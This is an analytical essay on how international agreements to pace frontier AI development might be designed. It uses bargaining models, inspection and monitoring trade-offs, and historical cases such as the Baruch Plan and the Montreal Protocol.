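Nearly every country eventually joined, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Jaswant Singh, who soon became India's foreign minister, titled a 1998 essay *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. Many members without weapons complain that the five have not kept their side of the bargain. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty to ban nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has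 joined it.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar treaty for AI. The nuclear case shows that many followers will accept lower status if they get security and technology in exchange. It is much weaker evidence about whether leaders will accept restraint, because the treaty let the five nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals and set no limit on improving them. Under an agreement to pace AI, the leaders would have to slow down as well.

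Trailing in AI could also be riskier than trailing in nuclear weapons. A country without nuclear weapons can grow rich and remain independent under another country's protection. But if AI speeds up its own development, a follower that accepts a small gap may later see it grow too large to close.

### Paying for a lead without rewarding recklessness

Critics could object that a payment rewards the developer that created the danger. The objection is partly right. Danger alone doesn't earn the leader a larger payment, but dangerous behaviour that extends its lead can. Suppose the two sides always divide the gain from an agreement equally, so the leader gets 71.5. If the leader only makes the race more dangerous, raising q to 50 percent, it gets 62.5, because it has the most to lose from a catastrophe. If it instead cuts corners to raise its chance of winning to 90 percent, and q rises only to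 25 percent, it gets 77.5.

The agreement can reduce this reward by tying benefits to conduct. It could pay in instalments after inspections, or put part of the money into safety research. Similarly, under the domestic part of the proposal for an AI non-proliferation treaty, only developers that accept oversight could assemble the computing power needed for the largest training runs. A company's past lead would then help it qualify only if the company also followed the rules.

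The prospect of a favourable deal can also encourage developers to race before the terms are fixed. If developers split the gain equally, each extra percentage point in the leader's chance of winning is worth 0.8 points in the negotiations, exactly as much as in the race. Talks therefore don't weaken the incentive to get ahead, and announcing that next year's compute will determine everyone's permits would strengthen it.

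A cutoff date in the past removes this incentive. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968, no country could still qualify as a nuclear-weapon state by testing a bomb, because the deadline had passed 18 months earlier. The United States also allocated sulphur dioxide permits based on past years. In AI, where the order can change within months, an old date may reward a developer that no longer leads and give the new leader too little reason to join. Bova and colleagues find that before a clear leader emerges, when no company knows who will pay, companies can often agree on a clause that makes everyone safer and better off. By contrast, rewarding developers for joining by a certain date gives them a reason to sign early but doesn't settle how much a lead is worth.

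Followers may reject even a generous deal if it makes second place permanent. In the example, a follower does better with any share above 17 percent than it would by racing, if it cares only about its own expected reward. But a state that expects its rival's advantage to grow may prefer poor odds in a race now to depending on that rival later. Fixed review dates, access to technology and a veto over new restrictions could make second place easier to accept.

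The shares could also change over time. Suppose the leader receives 85 percent of the benefits in the first half of the agreement and 65 percent in the second. If the halves are equally valuable, its average share is 75 percent, which is inside the bargaining range. But the follower starts with less than its minimum and has to trust that its share will rise later. The leader will have already received its larger share and may want to leave once its share falls below what it could get by racing. This schedule therefore works only if both sides can make the later terms binding.

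## Why secrecy and shifting power can break a bargain both sides want

A promise to share benefits later is worth little if the party making it will by then be strong enough to demand more. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used this problem to help explain why states fight. War destroys value, so some settlement that both sides prefer should exist. But rational governments may have no way to bind themselves to it, which Fearon calls a commitment problem. They may also fail to reach it because they hide their true strength to get better terms. Either obstacle can keep a leading AI developer out of an agreement that would benefit it greatly.

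### A deal the follower will want to reopen

Suppose the follower in the starting example accepts a deal worth 31 to it and 64 to the leader, because racing would give it only 16. The leader then slows down and the follower catches up, until each has an even chance of winning a race.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Racing at the start | 64 | 16 |
| Original deal | 64 | 31 |
| Racing after the follower catches up | 40 | 40 |
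| New deal that splits the gain equally | 47.5 | 47.5 |

Racing is now worth 40 to the follower, so it can credibly threaten to leave unless it gets better terms. The two sides would still gain 15 points in total by avoiding a race, and if they split that gain equally, each gets 47.5. A leader that foresees this will refuse the agreement at the start, because 47.5 is less than the 64 it can expect from racing today. The follower then ends up with 16 instead of 31.

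Promising the leader a larger share doesn't help, because the follower could reopen those terms too. The problem can arise without bad intentions, and even when each state understands the other's motives perfectly, as Fearon assumes. In 1914, for example, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid a preventive attack, but Fearon argues that such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing.

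In Fearon's model, a rising state has a probability p₁ of winning a war now and p₂ from the next period onwards. The declining state loses c by fighting, and both states value a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff today. The declining state attacks now if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

If δ is 0.9, the whole future is worth ten times one period's benefits. Suppose war costs the declining state twice one period's benefits, a fifth of that total, and the rising state now has a 20 percent chance of winning. The declining state attacks if it expects that chance to rise above about 24 percent. The threshold is so low partly because the rising state makes all the offers in this model and keeps everything both states save by avoiding war. For an AI leader, the equivalent of attacking can be refusing to slow down.

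*War as a Commitment Problem* identifies large, rapid shifts in power as the common cause of several bargaining failures, including those that occur when states bargain over something that affects their future bargaining power. AI capability is a clear example, because a concession on it changes what each side can demand in the next negotiation, whereas a cash payment of the same value may not.

Whether both sides can accept an agreement also depends on when its benefits arrive. Suppose the leader takes all the benefits until the follower catches up, and half of them afterwards. The leader can accept if at least 35 percent of the total benefits arrive before the follower catches up, and the follower can accept if no more than 66 percent do. If most of the value comes from the final, most powerful systems, the early benefits may be too small to compensate the leader.

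A follower faces the same problem if it expects the leader to extend its lead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning and argues that this situation creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

### Why a lasting agreement is harder to negotiate

If the two sides could make an agreement last, each would have more reason to hold out for better terms. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models cooperation in two phases. States first hold out for the terms they prefer, giving up the benefits of cooperation until one side concedes. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the threat of retaliation can keep both from cheating. When states care more about the future, that threat is more effective, but holding out is also more valuable.

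Suppose a side gains 1 point a month from better terms but loses 6 points by delaying the agreement to get them. Holding out loses it 3 points overall if the agreement lasts three months, but gains it 54 points if the agreement lasts five years. In Fearon's model, the side that loses less from delay can hold out longer, which gives the more powerful state an advantage. This gives an AI leader another reason to refuse early offers, even when it wants an agreement eventually.

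Fearon's main example is the early Cold War. In a 1955 memo, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, so the greater American potential was a bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished." The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could reach, a deadlock that no feasible Soviet offer could have broken. Fearon instead sees a costly standoff in which American leaders expected to get better terms by waiting, so a better offer might have ended it.

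Studies of trade and financial negotiations also find that governments argue more about who should make concessions than about cheating. However, Fearon acknowledges that this evidence is biased. Governments may never start serious talks when they expect cheating to be impossible to control, so those cases don't appear in studies of negotiations.

The political scientist Dustin Tingley finds that concern for the future can also make commitment problems worse. A party that expects its position to weaken has more reason to reject a deal that would leave both sides better off if it cares more about the later period. Short, renewable AI agreements would give both sides less reason to hold out over the opening terms, but each renewal would let a follower that has grown stronger ask for more.

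### What inspection costs a leader

Openness can prevent some commitment problems. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro show that a state's military investments don't lead to war if its rivals can fully observe them, because the rivals can deter the investments before they shift the balance of power. In AI, openness could stop a follower from secretly building a large data centre, but not from catching up in ways that the agreement allows.

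A leader also has more to lose than a follower from being open about its work. Inspectors who check a training run may learn how the leader designs its models, prepares its data and connects its chips. Suppose the two sides have divided the gain equally, giving the leader 71.5 and the follower 23.5. The follower does better by racing once its chance of winning exceeds about 29 percent. Its chance was 20 percent to begin with, so inspections that raised it by more than about nine percentage points would break the agreement.

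Inspectors may also discover weaknesses, such as poor security around model weights or a data centre that depends on one power line. A rival could use this information for theft or sabotage.

The size of the lead is also valuable information. If everyone believes the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, an equal division of the gain gives it 71.5. If inspections show that its chance is really 65 percent, racing is worth 52 to it and an equal division gives it only 59.5. A leader whose lead is smaller than others believe therefore loses 12 points by letting inspectors into its laboratories.

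A leader whose private models are much better than its public ones has the opposite problem. Revealing the private models might win it better terms, but could also help rivals copy them or prepare a defence. Before the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, the Japanese government knew that its army was stronger than Russian leaders believed. Fearon argues that it could not use this knowledge to win concessions. Russia would not have believed an unsupported claim, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

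Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this conflict between openness and security is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating that the inspected state prefers to comply. They must also reveal little enough that the inspecting state prefers the deal to using what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces. If deterring cheating takes more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible. If inspections revealed nothing useful in a conflict, some level of openness would always support a deal in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

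Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three very different settings:

- **Between the world wars**, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could see such large ships being built over several years. They did not limit armies or air forces. Britain resisted the inspections this would have required, partly because they would have revealed how little war material it had.
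- **After the 1991 Gulf War**, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his security. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.
- **In the 1980s**, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept the same inspections itself. The two countries agreed on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty after designing narrower ones.

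These cases show that governments take the security risks of inspections seriously, but they can't show how often those risks were what prevented an agreement. Fearon notes that when American military leaders said they opposed a nuclear arms deal because cheating would be hard to detect, they often just disliked the terms. A leading AI company could similarly use trade secrets as an excuse to reject limits it opposes for other reasons. One test is whether it would accept the same limits under inspections that protected its secrets.

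By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, a very large data centre is like a battleship in being hard to hide, but like an aircraft factory in having both civilian and military uses. The same chips can serve customers, train a forbidden model or run military software. Better algorithms are even harder for outsiders to see. Inspectors therefore get closer to a data centre's secrets when they check what it is doing than when they only confirm that it exists.

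### How the time to respond shrinks during a pause

Gan shows why an agreement that stops both sides where they are may not prevent a shift in power. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later can catch up faster, even though the visible gap in capability has not changed.

The follower in Gan's model advances in two ways. It does its own research, at speed a, and it learns from the leader through diffusion, the spread of ideas. Each month, diffusion closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap, G. If the leader stops and a stays constant, the follower catches up after

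(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. If diffusion initially contributes about four times as much as the follower's own research, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead in months. Without diffusion, it takes only as long as the lead itself.

Gan's main example assumes that a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. That figure comes from the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of diffusion to match it. In the full model, computing power also doubles every six months. A follower that begins to cheat a year into the pause then needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that begins after two years needs 5.7.

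The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart work. Inspectors must find the cheating within the window, because after that the leader can't restart before the follower catches up. If inspectors make m findings a month on average and the window is w months long, their chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − exp(−mw).

With the payoffs from the first game table, cooperation is worth 2.5, a mutual race 1.0 and undetected cheating 3.2. Deterring cheating requires a monitoring level m of at least 0.383/w, where w is the length of the window in months. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, so neither will accept it if 27m exceeds 1.5, the gain from cooperating rather than racing. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

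| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Value of the deal after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Both countries prefer the deal to the race until month 18.9. After that, stronger monitoring could still deter cheating, but both would rather race than accept that much monitoring.

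Cooperation can last longer, until month 25.5, if the agreement also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, which makes cooperation safer and more valuable. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts through month 31.8. By then, too little of the 36-month pause remains for a cheat to catch up before the scheduled restart, so the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries can't cooperate even at the start.

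These dates illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts for a real treaty. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost, and the dates change a great deal with other inputs. If computing power doubles every three months, cooperation ends at month 10.9. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind can catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement at the baseline monitoring cost.

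Greater danger can make cheating harder to deter. The main results use the catastrophe risks from the first game, which are 10 percent if both countries hold back and 40 percent if both race. In the AI Futures Project scenario behind the rest of the model, the risk is about 80 percent if both race from the start. At that risk, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond is not credible. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to work, but rising monitoring costs end cooperation at month 10.4.

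Assuming that a follower wins by overtaking the halted leader may make an agreement look more fragile than it is. In Gan's example, a leader that waits out the full pause can still reach the most advanced level of AI first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. Cheating succeeds in the model only if a temporary lead is valuable, perhaps because the follower can use it to gain military or economic power.

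Other assumptions make an agreement look more robust than it is. Gan counts the money and staff that monitoring requires but not the secrets it exposes. If those secrets doubled the leader's cost per unit of monitoring, the leader would refuse the agreement from the start. At the minimum level of monitoring, a follower that cheats still has a 68 percent chance of escaping detection in time. The risk of being caught is enough to deter a government with exactly these payoffs, but few leaders would rely on it for their security. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that pacing fails when progress stays hidden for too long.

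### The Baruch Plan

The United States faced many of these problems in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. In March, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international authority to own uranium mines and run the most dangerous plants. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have warning and plants of their own.

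Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June, adding punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would wait until the system of control was working before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and gave the authority its full knowledge.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order five days later. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, leaving controls for later. At the end of December, the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

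Historians disagree about why the plan failed. Barton Bernstein's *The Quest for Security* (1974) concluded that neither government would take the risks the other required. This explanation fits Fearon's commitment problem. The Soviet Union would have had to give up its programme and open its territory while the United States still had bombs. If the Americans later refused to disarm, the Soviet Union could not have recovered the time and secrecy it had lost. President Truman had the opposite fear, and told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure others couldn't arm.

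Another explanation is that Stalin would have rejected any plan that left the Soviet Union without a bomb. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes how, in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build one. This is strong evidence that better wording would not have been enough. But it doesn't establish Stalin's motive, since a government that expected the United States to keep its monopoly would also have wanted its own bomb.

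The terms gave Moscow further reasons to refuse. The United States and its friends had a majority at the United Nations, so an authority without a veto could have acted against the Soviet Union. Inspections could also have revealed Soviet weaknesses and possible targets. The United States had its own secrets to protect, including how few bombs it had (about nine in mid-1946).

Overconfidence may have made the Americans less willing to compromise, since a government that expects a long lead has little reason to offer better terms quickly. Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime atomic bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build its own bomb.

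The order of the steps protected the United States from being cheated, but left the Soviet Union relying on an American promise to disarm later. A similar AI agreement might require followers to declare their chips and admit inspectors while the leader kept its most capable models in use. Followers would have good reason to doubt that the leader would ever make its largest concession.

### Making the bargain easier to keep

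#### Staged steps

An agreement can divide the concessions so that neither side has to give up most of its protection at once. In the first example, the follower has no reason to leave a deal worth 31 until its chance of winning a race exceeds about 39 percent. The leader could therefore slow down until the follower approached that point, and then both could advance at the same rate. This would preserve part of the lead and keep the original terms acceptable to the follower. However, the two sides would need a fairly accurate measure of the gap, which both have reason to misrepresent.

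The follower could also compensate the leader before it catches up. If it gave the leader 16.5 points at the start and the two later split the agreement's benefits equally, the leader would receive 64 and the follower 31. The leader would no longer depend on a promise that the follower will want to break. But the follower would have to find the money, technology or other benefits before it had gained anything from the agreement.

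Fearon suggests that a rising state can avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength. A follower in AI might limit its purchases of new chips or put them in data centres that both sides can monitor. In Gan's model, the response window shrinks because the catch-up time falls during the pause, and that happens only because computing power grows. These limits would address that cause.

#### Inspection that reveals less

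The 1987 missile treaty shows how narrower inspections can help. American negotiators devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles made there. Coe and Vaynman argue that this changed how both sides saw the risk, enough for them to accept inspections. The American government accepted that some violations might go undetected.

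The chips that Aarne and Petrie propose could serve a similar purpose in AI by letting a developer prove its compliance without handing over code or model weights. But a rival might fear that the chip's designer had added a secret way to control it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two opposing blocs could each supply a security processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed.

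Random checks could help detect tampering during manufacture. If inspectors examined one device in every thousand, they would have about a 63 percent chance of selecting at least one of 1,000 altered devices. These checks would not reveal a secret data centre using unregistered chips, so the system would also need to track chip production.

Another option is a trusted third party that inspects both sides and reports only whether they are complying. Coe and Vaynman warn that a state may doubt the inspector's impartiality or fear that its rival has spies on the inspection team, as the CIA reportedly did in Iraq. Evaluators inside AI companies would need similar limits on what they could report.

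#### Faster detection and response

Some agreements can avoid intrusive inspection. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere was practical because each side could detect the other's tests from outside and resume its own. Satellites later made it possible to check limits on large missiles. Similar methods could help find big AI data centres, but would reveal much less about the work inside them. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) cautions that technologies such as small satellites and AI don't always make arms control easier, because the information they collect can also give a military advantage.

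Inspections must also detect violations sooner as a pause continues. In Gan's example, the follower initially needs 12 months to catch up, so detecting a violation within ten months is soon enough. A year later, the follower needs only 8.6 months, so the same inspection system would detect the cheating too late. The agreement could instead schedule an earlier restart.

Quick detection achieves little if the leader takes months to respond. In Gan's example, a one-month delay in restarting shortens the period of cooperation from 18.9 months to 14.8, and a two-month delay to 10.9. The leader would therefore need to keep staff and computing power ready to restart development quickly, but rivals might struggle to tell this from preparation to cheat.

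## Benefits for those who join early

A leader that accepts an agreement's terms and trusts its inspectors may still prefer to join later. Early members pay to set up inspections, slow down while most of the industry doesn't, and find out which rules fail in practice. A developer that waits avoids these burdens. It also benefits from the members' restraint, because a lower risk of catastrophe protects non-members too. If every developer decides to wait for these reasons, the agreement will have no members.

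An early-adopter benefit gives developers a reason to join an agreement sooner. It is available only to those who join before a set date or before enough others have joined, so a developer that holds out gets less of it or none.

### A chain that starts with a follower

Suppose the leader holds 40 percent of frontier AI capacity and four followers hold 15 percent each. Coverage is the share of this capacity that is inside the agreement and verified. Membership is worth 40 times coverage a year to each member, and coverage includes that member's own capacity. Joining costs the leader 30 a year and each follower 10. For now, staying out is worth nothing.

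| Next to join | Coverage after joining | Value of membership | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First follower | 15% | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| Second follower | 30% | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Third follower | 45% | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Fourth follower | 60% | 24 | 10 | 14 |
| Leader | 100% | 40 | 30 | 10 |

A bonus just above 4 brings in one follower, and everyone else then joins without being paid. The leader would join even before the fourth follower did, since membership would already be worth 34 to it. If the organiser approached the leader first, membership would be worth only 16 to it, so it would need a bonus just above 14. Paying a follower to join first may therefore be the cheapest way to win over the developer with the most to lose.

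The example assumes that each developer looks only at who has already joined. A follower needs the bonus because it is unsure whether the others will join. If it were certain they would, the net gain of 30 a year would be enough reason to join.

The followers' costs may also be higher while the leader is still racing, because they fall further behind. If the leader's absence from the agreement added 4 a year to each follower's cost, the first follower would need more than 8 and the second more than 2.

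The timing of the bonus matters as much as its size. Suppose the organiser pays every developer 5 in its first year of membership, regardless of when it joins. The first follower loses 4 during the year when no other follower has joined, so it comes out 1 ahead. A follower that joins a year later collects the same 5 without that loss, so over the two years it ends up 4 better off than the first. Every follower would therefore rather join second. Joining first becomes the better choice only if the bonus falls by more than 4 from one year to the next.

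A deadline can produce that fall if developers believe the organiser will enforce it. They may not, since an organiser with too few members by then has an obvious reason to extend it. The organiser could instead reserve the bonus for the first one or two members. Developers would then have to worry that a rival might claim it first, though they would feel little pressure if no rival seemed likely to join.

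### When the leader does better outside

Now suppose that the others' restraint is worth 30 times coverage to a leader that stays out. Once all four followers have joined, the leader gets 18 by staying out and 10 by joining, so the chain stops before the leader joins. The organiser can pay the leader a further bonus of more than 8 or make staying out less attractive.

The bonus would have to continue every year, because otherwise the leader could collect it once and leave. The followers could afford this, because the leader's entry raises each follower's net gain from 14 to 30. Each could contribute slightly more than 2 and still be much better off, but each would prefer the other three to pay. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) describes the same difficulty in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Once developing countries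 received payments, the problem of cutting emissions became one of getting rich countries to pay.

The leader's advantage from staying out is known as free-riding, and it limits what any voluntary agreement can do. In Barrett's work on self-enforcing agreements, membership is stable when no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) points out that "self-enforcing" here refers only to membership. Most of these models assume that members do what they promised.

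A chapter published by the FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, works through Barrett's model with ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. If i's own effort is q and the total effort of all countries is Q, country i gets

wQ − cq²/2,

where w is the value of each unit of effort to every country and c sets how quickly the cost rises. A country acting alone chooses q = w/c. Members of an agreement also count the benefit to one another, so if there are n of them, each chooses q = nw/c. The table uses the chapter's values, with w at 10 and c at 0.25.

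| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

Three countries form a stable agreement. If one leaves, it gets 4,600 as an outsider, the same as it got as a member, so it has no reason to leave. If a fourth joins, its payoff falls from 6,200 to 5,600, so it stays out. Full membership would be worth 20,000 to each country, but any one of them could get 32,600 by leaving. The stable agreement achieves only about 12 percent of the gain from full cooperation.

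The result is less discouraging for AI than for climate policy because AI has fewer important players. In this model, the stable agreement has three members whenever there are at least three countries. With four identical developers, such an agreement would capture two thirds of the possible gain. The developer left outside would still do best, and if the developers differed, the leader would be an obvious candidate to stay out.

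Early-adopter benefits also have a weakness, because the countries that join later can need larger bonuses. In the FAO chapter, the fourth country would need a bonus of 600 to join, while the tenth would need 12,600. Each new member makes the others do more, so staying out becomes more attractive. In the joining chain, by contrast, a member's duties never change, and only the first follower needs help. An early bonus can get an agreement started, but it won't persuade a late joiner that gains more by staying out, and raising the bonus for late joiners would encourage everyone to wait.

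### Making membership the price of market access

The alternative is to form a club, an agreement whose members can withhold its benefits from outsiders. An AI club can't withhold the lower risk of catastrophe, since that protects the leader whether or not it joins. The club would have to deny the leader something else it values at more than 8 a year, such as customers or equipment.

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) tests this idea with a model of 15 countries and regions. Members agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. In one example, the carbon price is $25 a ton, the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

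| Effect on the United States of joining | No tariff | 4% tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of cutting emissions | −11.6 | −11.6 |
| Extra climate damage avoided | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Gain from taxing non-members' goods | 0 | 36.7 |
| Members' tariffs avoided | 0 | 15.6 |
| Total | −8.2 | 44.1 |

Most of the change comes from the United States' gain as a member, which shrinks as more countries join because there are fewer outsiders to tax. The tariff therefore rewards early members as well as punishing holdouts. With a 2 percent tariff, the United States would gain $23 billion as the club's only member and lose $10 billion as the only country outside it.

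Nordhaus finds that no country joins a climate club without a tariff on non-members. With a carbon price of $25, a 3 percent tariff is enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation. With a price of $50, the tariff has to be about 5 percent. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff doesn't bring every country in, and with medium tariffs the average carbon price across the world is lower than it would be with a $50 target. Countries lose little by staying out of the stricter club because so many others stay out too. An AI club that required too much of leading developers could fail in the same way.

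Barrett explains how shutting out non-members can change the decision to join. Each country then wants to be in if enough others are, so joining becomes a coordination game like the stag hunt, even though the underlying problem is still a prisoner's dilemma. Exclusion is weakest when few countries have joined, which is when a bonus for early members helps most. It is strongest when only the leader remains outside.

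Nordhaus also gives a reason to prefer one rule for everyone over payments tailored to each member. If three regions divide a gain of 300 equally and any two can make a deal, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. Another pair can then overturn that deal with one of their own, and so on. Negotiated bonuses could lead AI developers to do the same.

Two of the model's assumptions are less convincing for AI. Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, but a leading AI power could cut off its own exports in response. In his model, members also profit from small tariffs, whereas an AI club's penalties might hurt its own members. A country that refuses to buy the leader's systems gives up the best tools available, and a chipmaker that can't sell to the leader loses a major customer. Barrett warns that countries may not carry out a threat that would hurt them as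 much as its target.

#### Certified countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify whether each country has adequate safety rules for civilian AI and enforces them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. Each country's own regulators would deal with its companies, so a country with leading developers would have less reason to fear that foreign inspectors would learn the developers' secrets.

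Aviation already works in a similar way. The UN's civil aviation agency audits countries against common safety standards, and the United States can bar airlines based in countries that don't meet them. Trager and colleagues would go further by eventually certifying only countries that enforce these trade limits. A country that kept trading freely with outsiders would then lose its own access. Members would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules, whereas the usual problem is getting them to coordinate on enforcement.

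They also suggest that a small group of countries could begin without waiting for everyone. That would change the choice facing other countries, because the small group's agreement would exist even if they refused a broader one.

These limits would put more pressure on followers than on the leader. American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a club that included the United States could withhold chips that nearly every follower needs. If the United States stayed out, the pressure would have to come from places such as Taiwan, which manufactures the most advanced chips, the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them, and the European Union, with its large market. Many of these governments rely on American military protection and might decide that a dispute with the United States wasn't worth putting that protection at risk.

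Software is also harder than aircraft to stop at a border. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that export controls would have to develop further to cover it. A ban could still affect large companies that buy AI openly through cloud services, but it would have less effect on a model that someone had copied and was running in secret.

A club could make lighter demands on some members. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) extends Nordhaus's model with a second tier of countries that must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price or face tariffs. In the model, the United States and the European Union form a stable first tier. They make extra emissions cuts because this obliges the second tier to cut more too. Total cuts are four and a half times what countries would make without coordination. An AI leader might like an arrangement in which slowing down made others slow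 down too. But if followers slowed down less than the leader did, they would catch up, so the arrangement would suit a leader only if it valued safety more than its lead.

### The Montreal Protocol and DuPont

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known environmental treaty that restricted trade with non-members. It limited substances that destroy ozone, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The original trade rule, *Article 4* (published by UNEP, the UN's environment agency), required members to ban imports of these substances from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. The treaty also provided for a list of products containing these substances, so that members could refuse those too. Members later extended the ban to more substances. Every country eventually joined.

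Barrett argues that the threat was credible because of trade leakage. If some countries stopped making CFCs but kept buying them from the rest, production would move to the others, so members had their own reason to close their markets. Once countries believed the threat, members rarely had to carry it out. Barrett doubts that the same method would work for climate change, because almost all goods involve some emissions. AI could pose a similar problem as companies use it to design, make and sell ordinary products.

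The treaty also had an unusual supporter in DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. After two chemists proposed in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, the company spent a decade arguing against early regulation. In September 1986 it endorsed international limits, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making the most damaging CFCs.

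*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains the change mainly by DuPont's commercial interests. CFCs had become a low-profit business with too many factories. DuPont had already identified possible substitutes, which would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large chemical companies could make them. Customers wouldn't pay that price while CFCs were available, so DuPont had stopped funding research on the substitutes in the early 1980s. An international limit on CFCs would create a market for the substitutes, which DuPont couldn't do alone.

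DuPont gave a different account. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas says the company followed the best available science. In an earlier statement, DuPont said it had opposed further rules because it expected any damage to be gradual, which left time for research. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week of the 1988 decision.

*Du Pont*, a Greenpeace case study, instead accuses the company of planning all along to control the market for replacements. An environmental lawyer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* welcomed the decision as a "late conversion". Smith (1998) notes that DuPont explained itself differently to different audiences, so its real strategy is hard to establish. Some observers suspected that expiring patents prompted the change, but DuPont officials denied it.

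The timing suggests that neither explanation is enough. DuPont had known about possible substitutes since the late 1970s and had not asked for a global limit, so the prospect of profit alone didn't persuade it to. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 made strict American regulation likely, and DuPont preferred an international treaty that would also bind its competitors. Maxwell and Briscoe report that its support depended on assurances that European producers wouldn't gain an advantage. By the time of the 1988 decision, the company had been moving towards substitutes for two years, so it may be true that its managers didn't discuss money that week.

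Falkner (2005) concludes more broadly from the ozone treaty that companies help shape international rules through the technologies they choose to develop. An AI leader might similarly support an agreement if it expected to meet the requirements better than its rivals, for example because customers would have to buy systems that had passed demanding tests. But DuPont was giving up an old product with poor profits and had something better to sell, while a pacing agreement would limit a leading AI company's most valuable product. The ozone case is therefore better evidence that leaders can welcome safety standards than that they will accept slower progress at the frontier.

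DuPont also gained less than it expected. Electronics companies switched to cleaning methods that needed no CFC-like chemicals. Congress taxed the profits from restricted supply and scheduled an eventual phase-out of the most widely used substitute. A developer that joins early takes a similar risk that the market or the law will change before it benefits.

### What else early members could receive

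A say in writing the rules may be worth more to a leader than any cash bonus. How an agreement defines a dangerous capability or counts compute could decide whether the leader has to delay its next model. Governments or founding members can offer this influence, which loses value as they settle the text. Trager and colleagues list three ways to give powerful countries more weight: votes based on economic size, permanent seats on the board, and decisions by consensus. They accept some loss of fairness because those countries might otherwise stay out.

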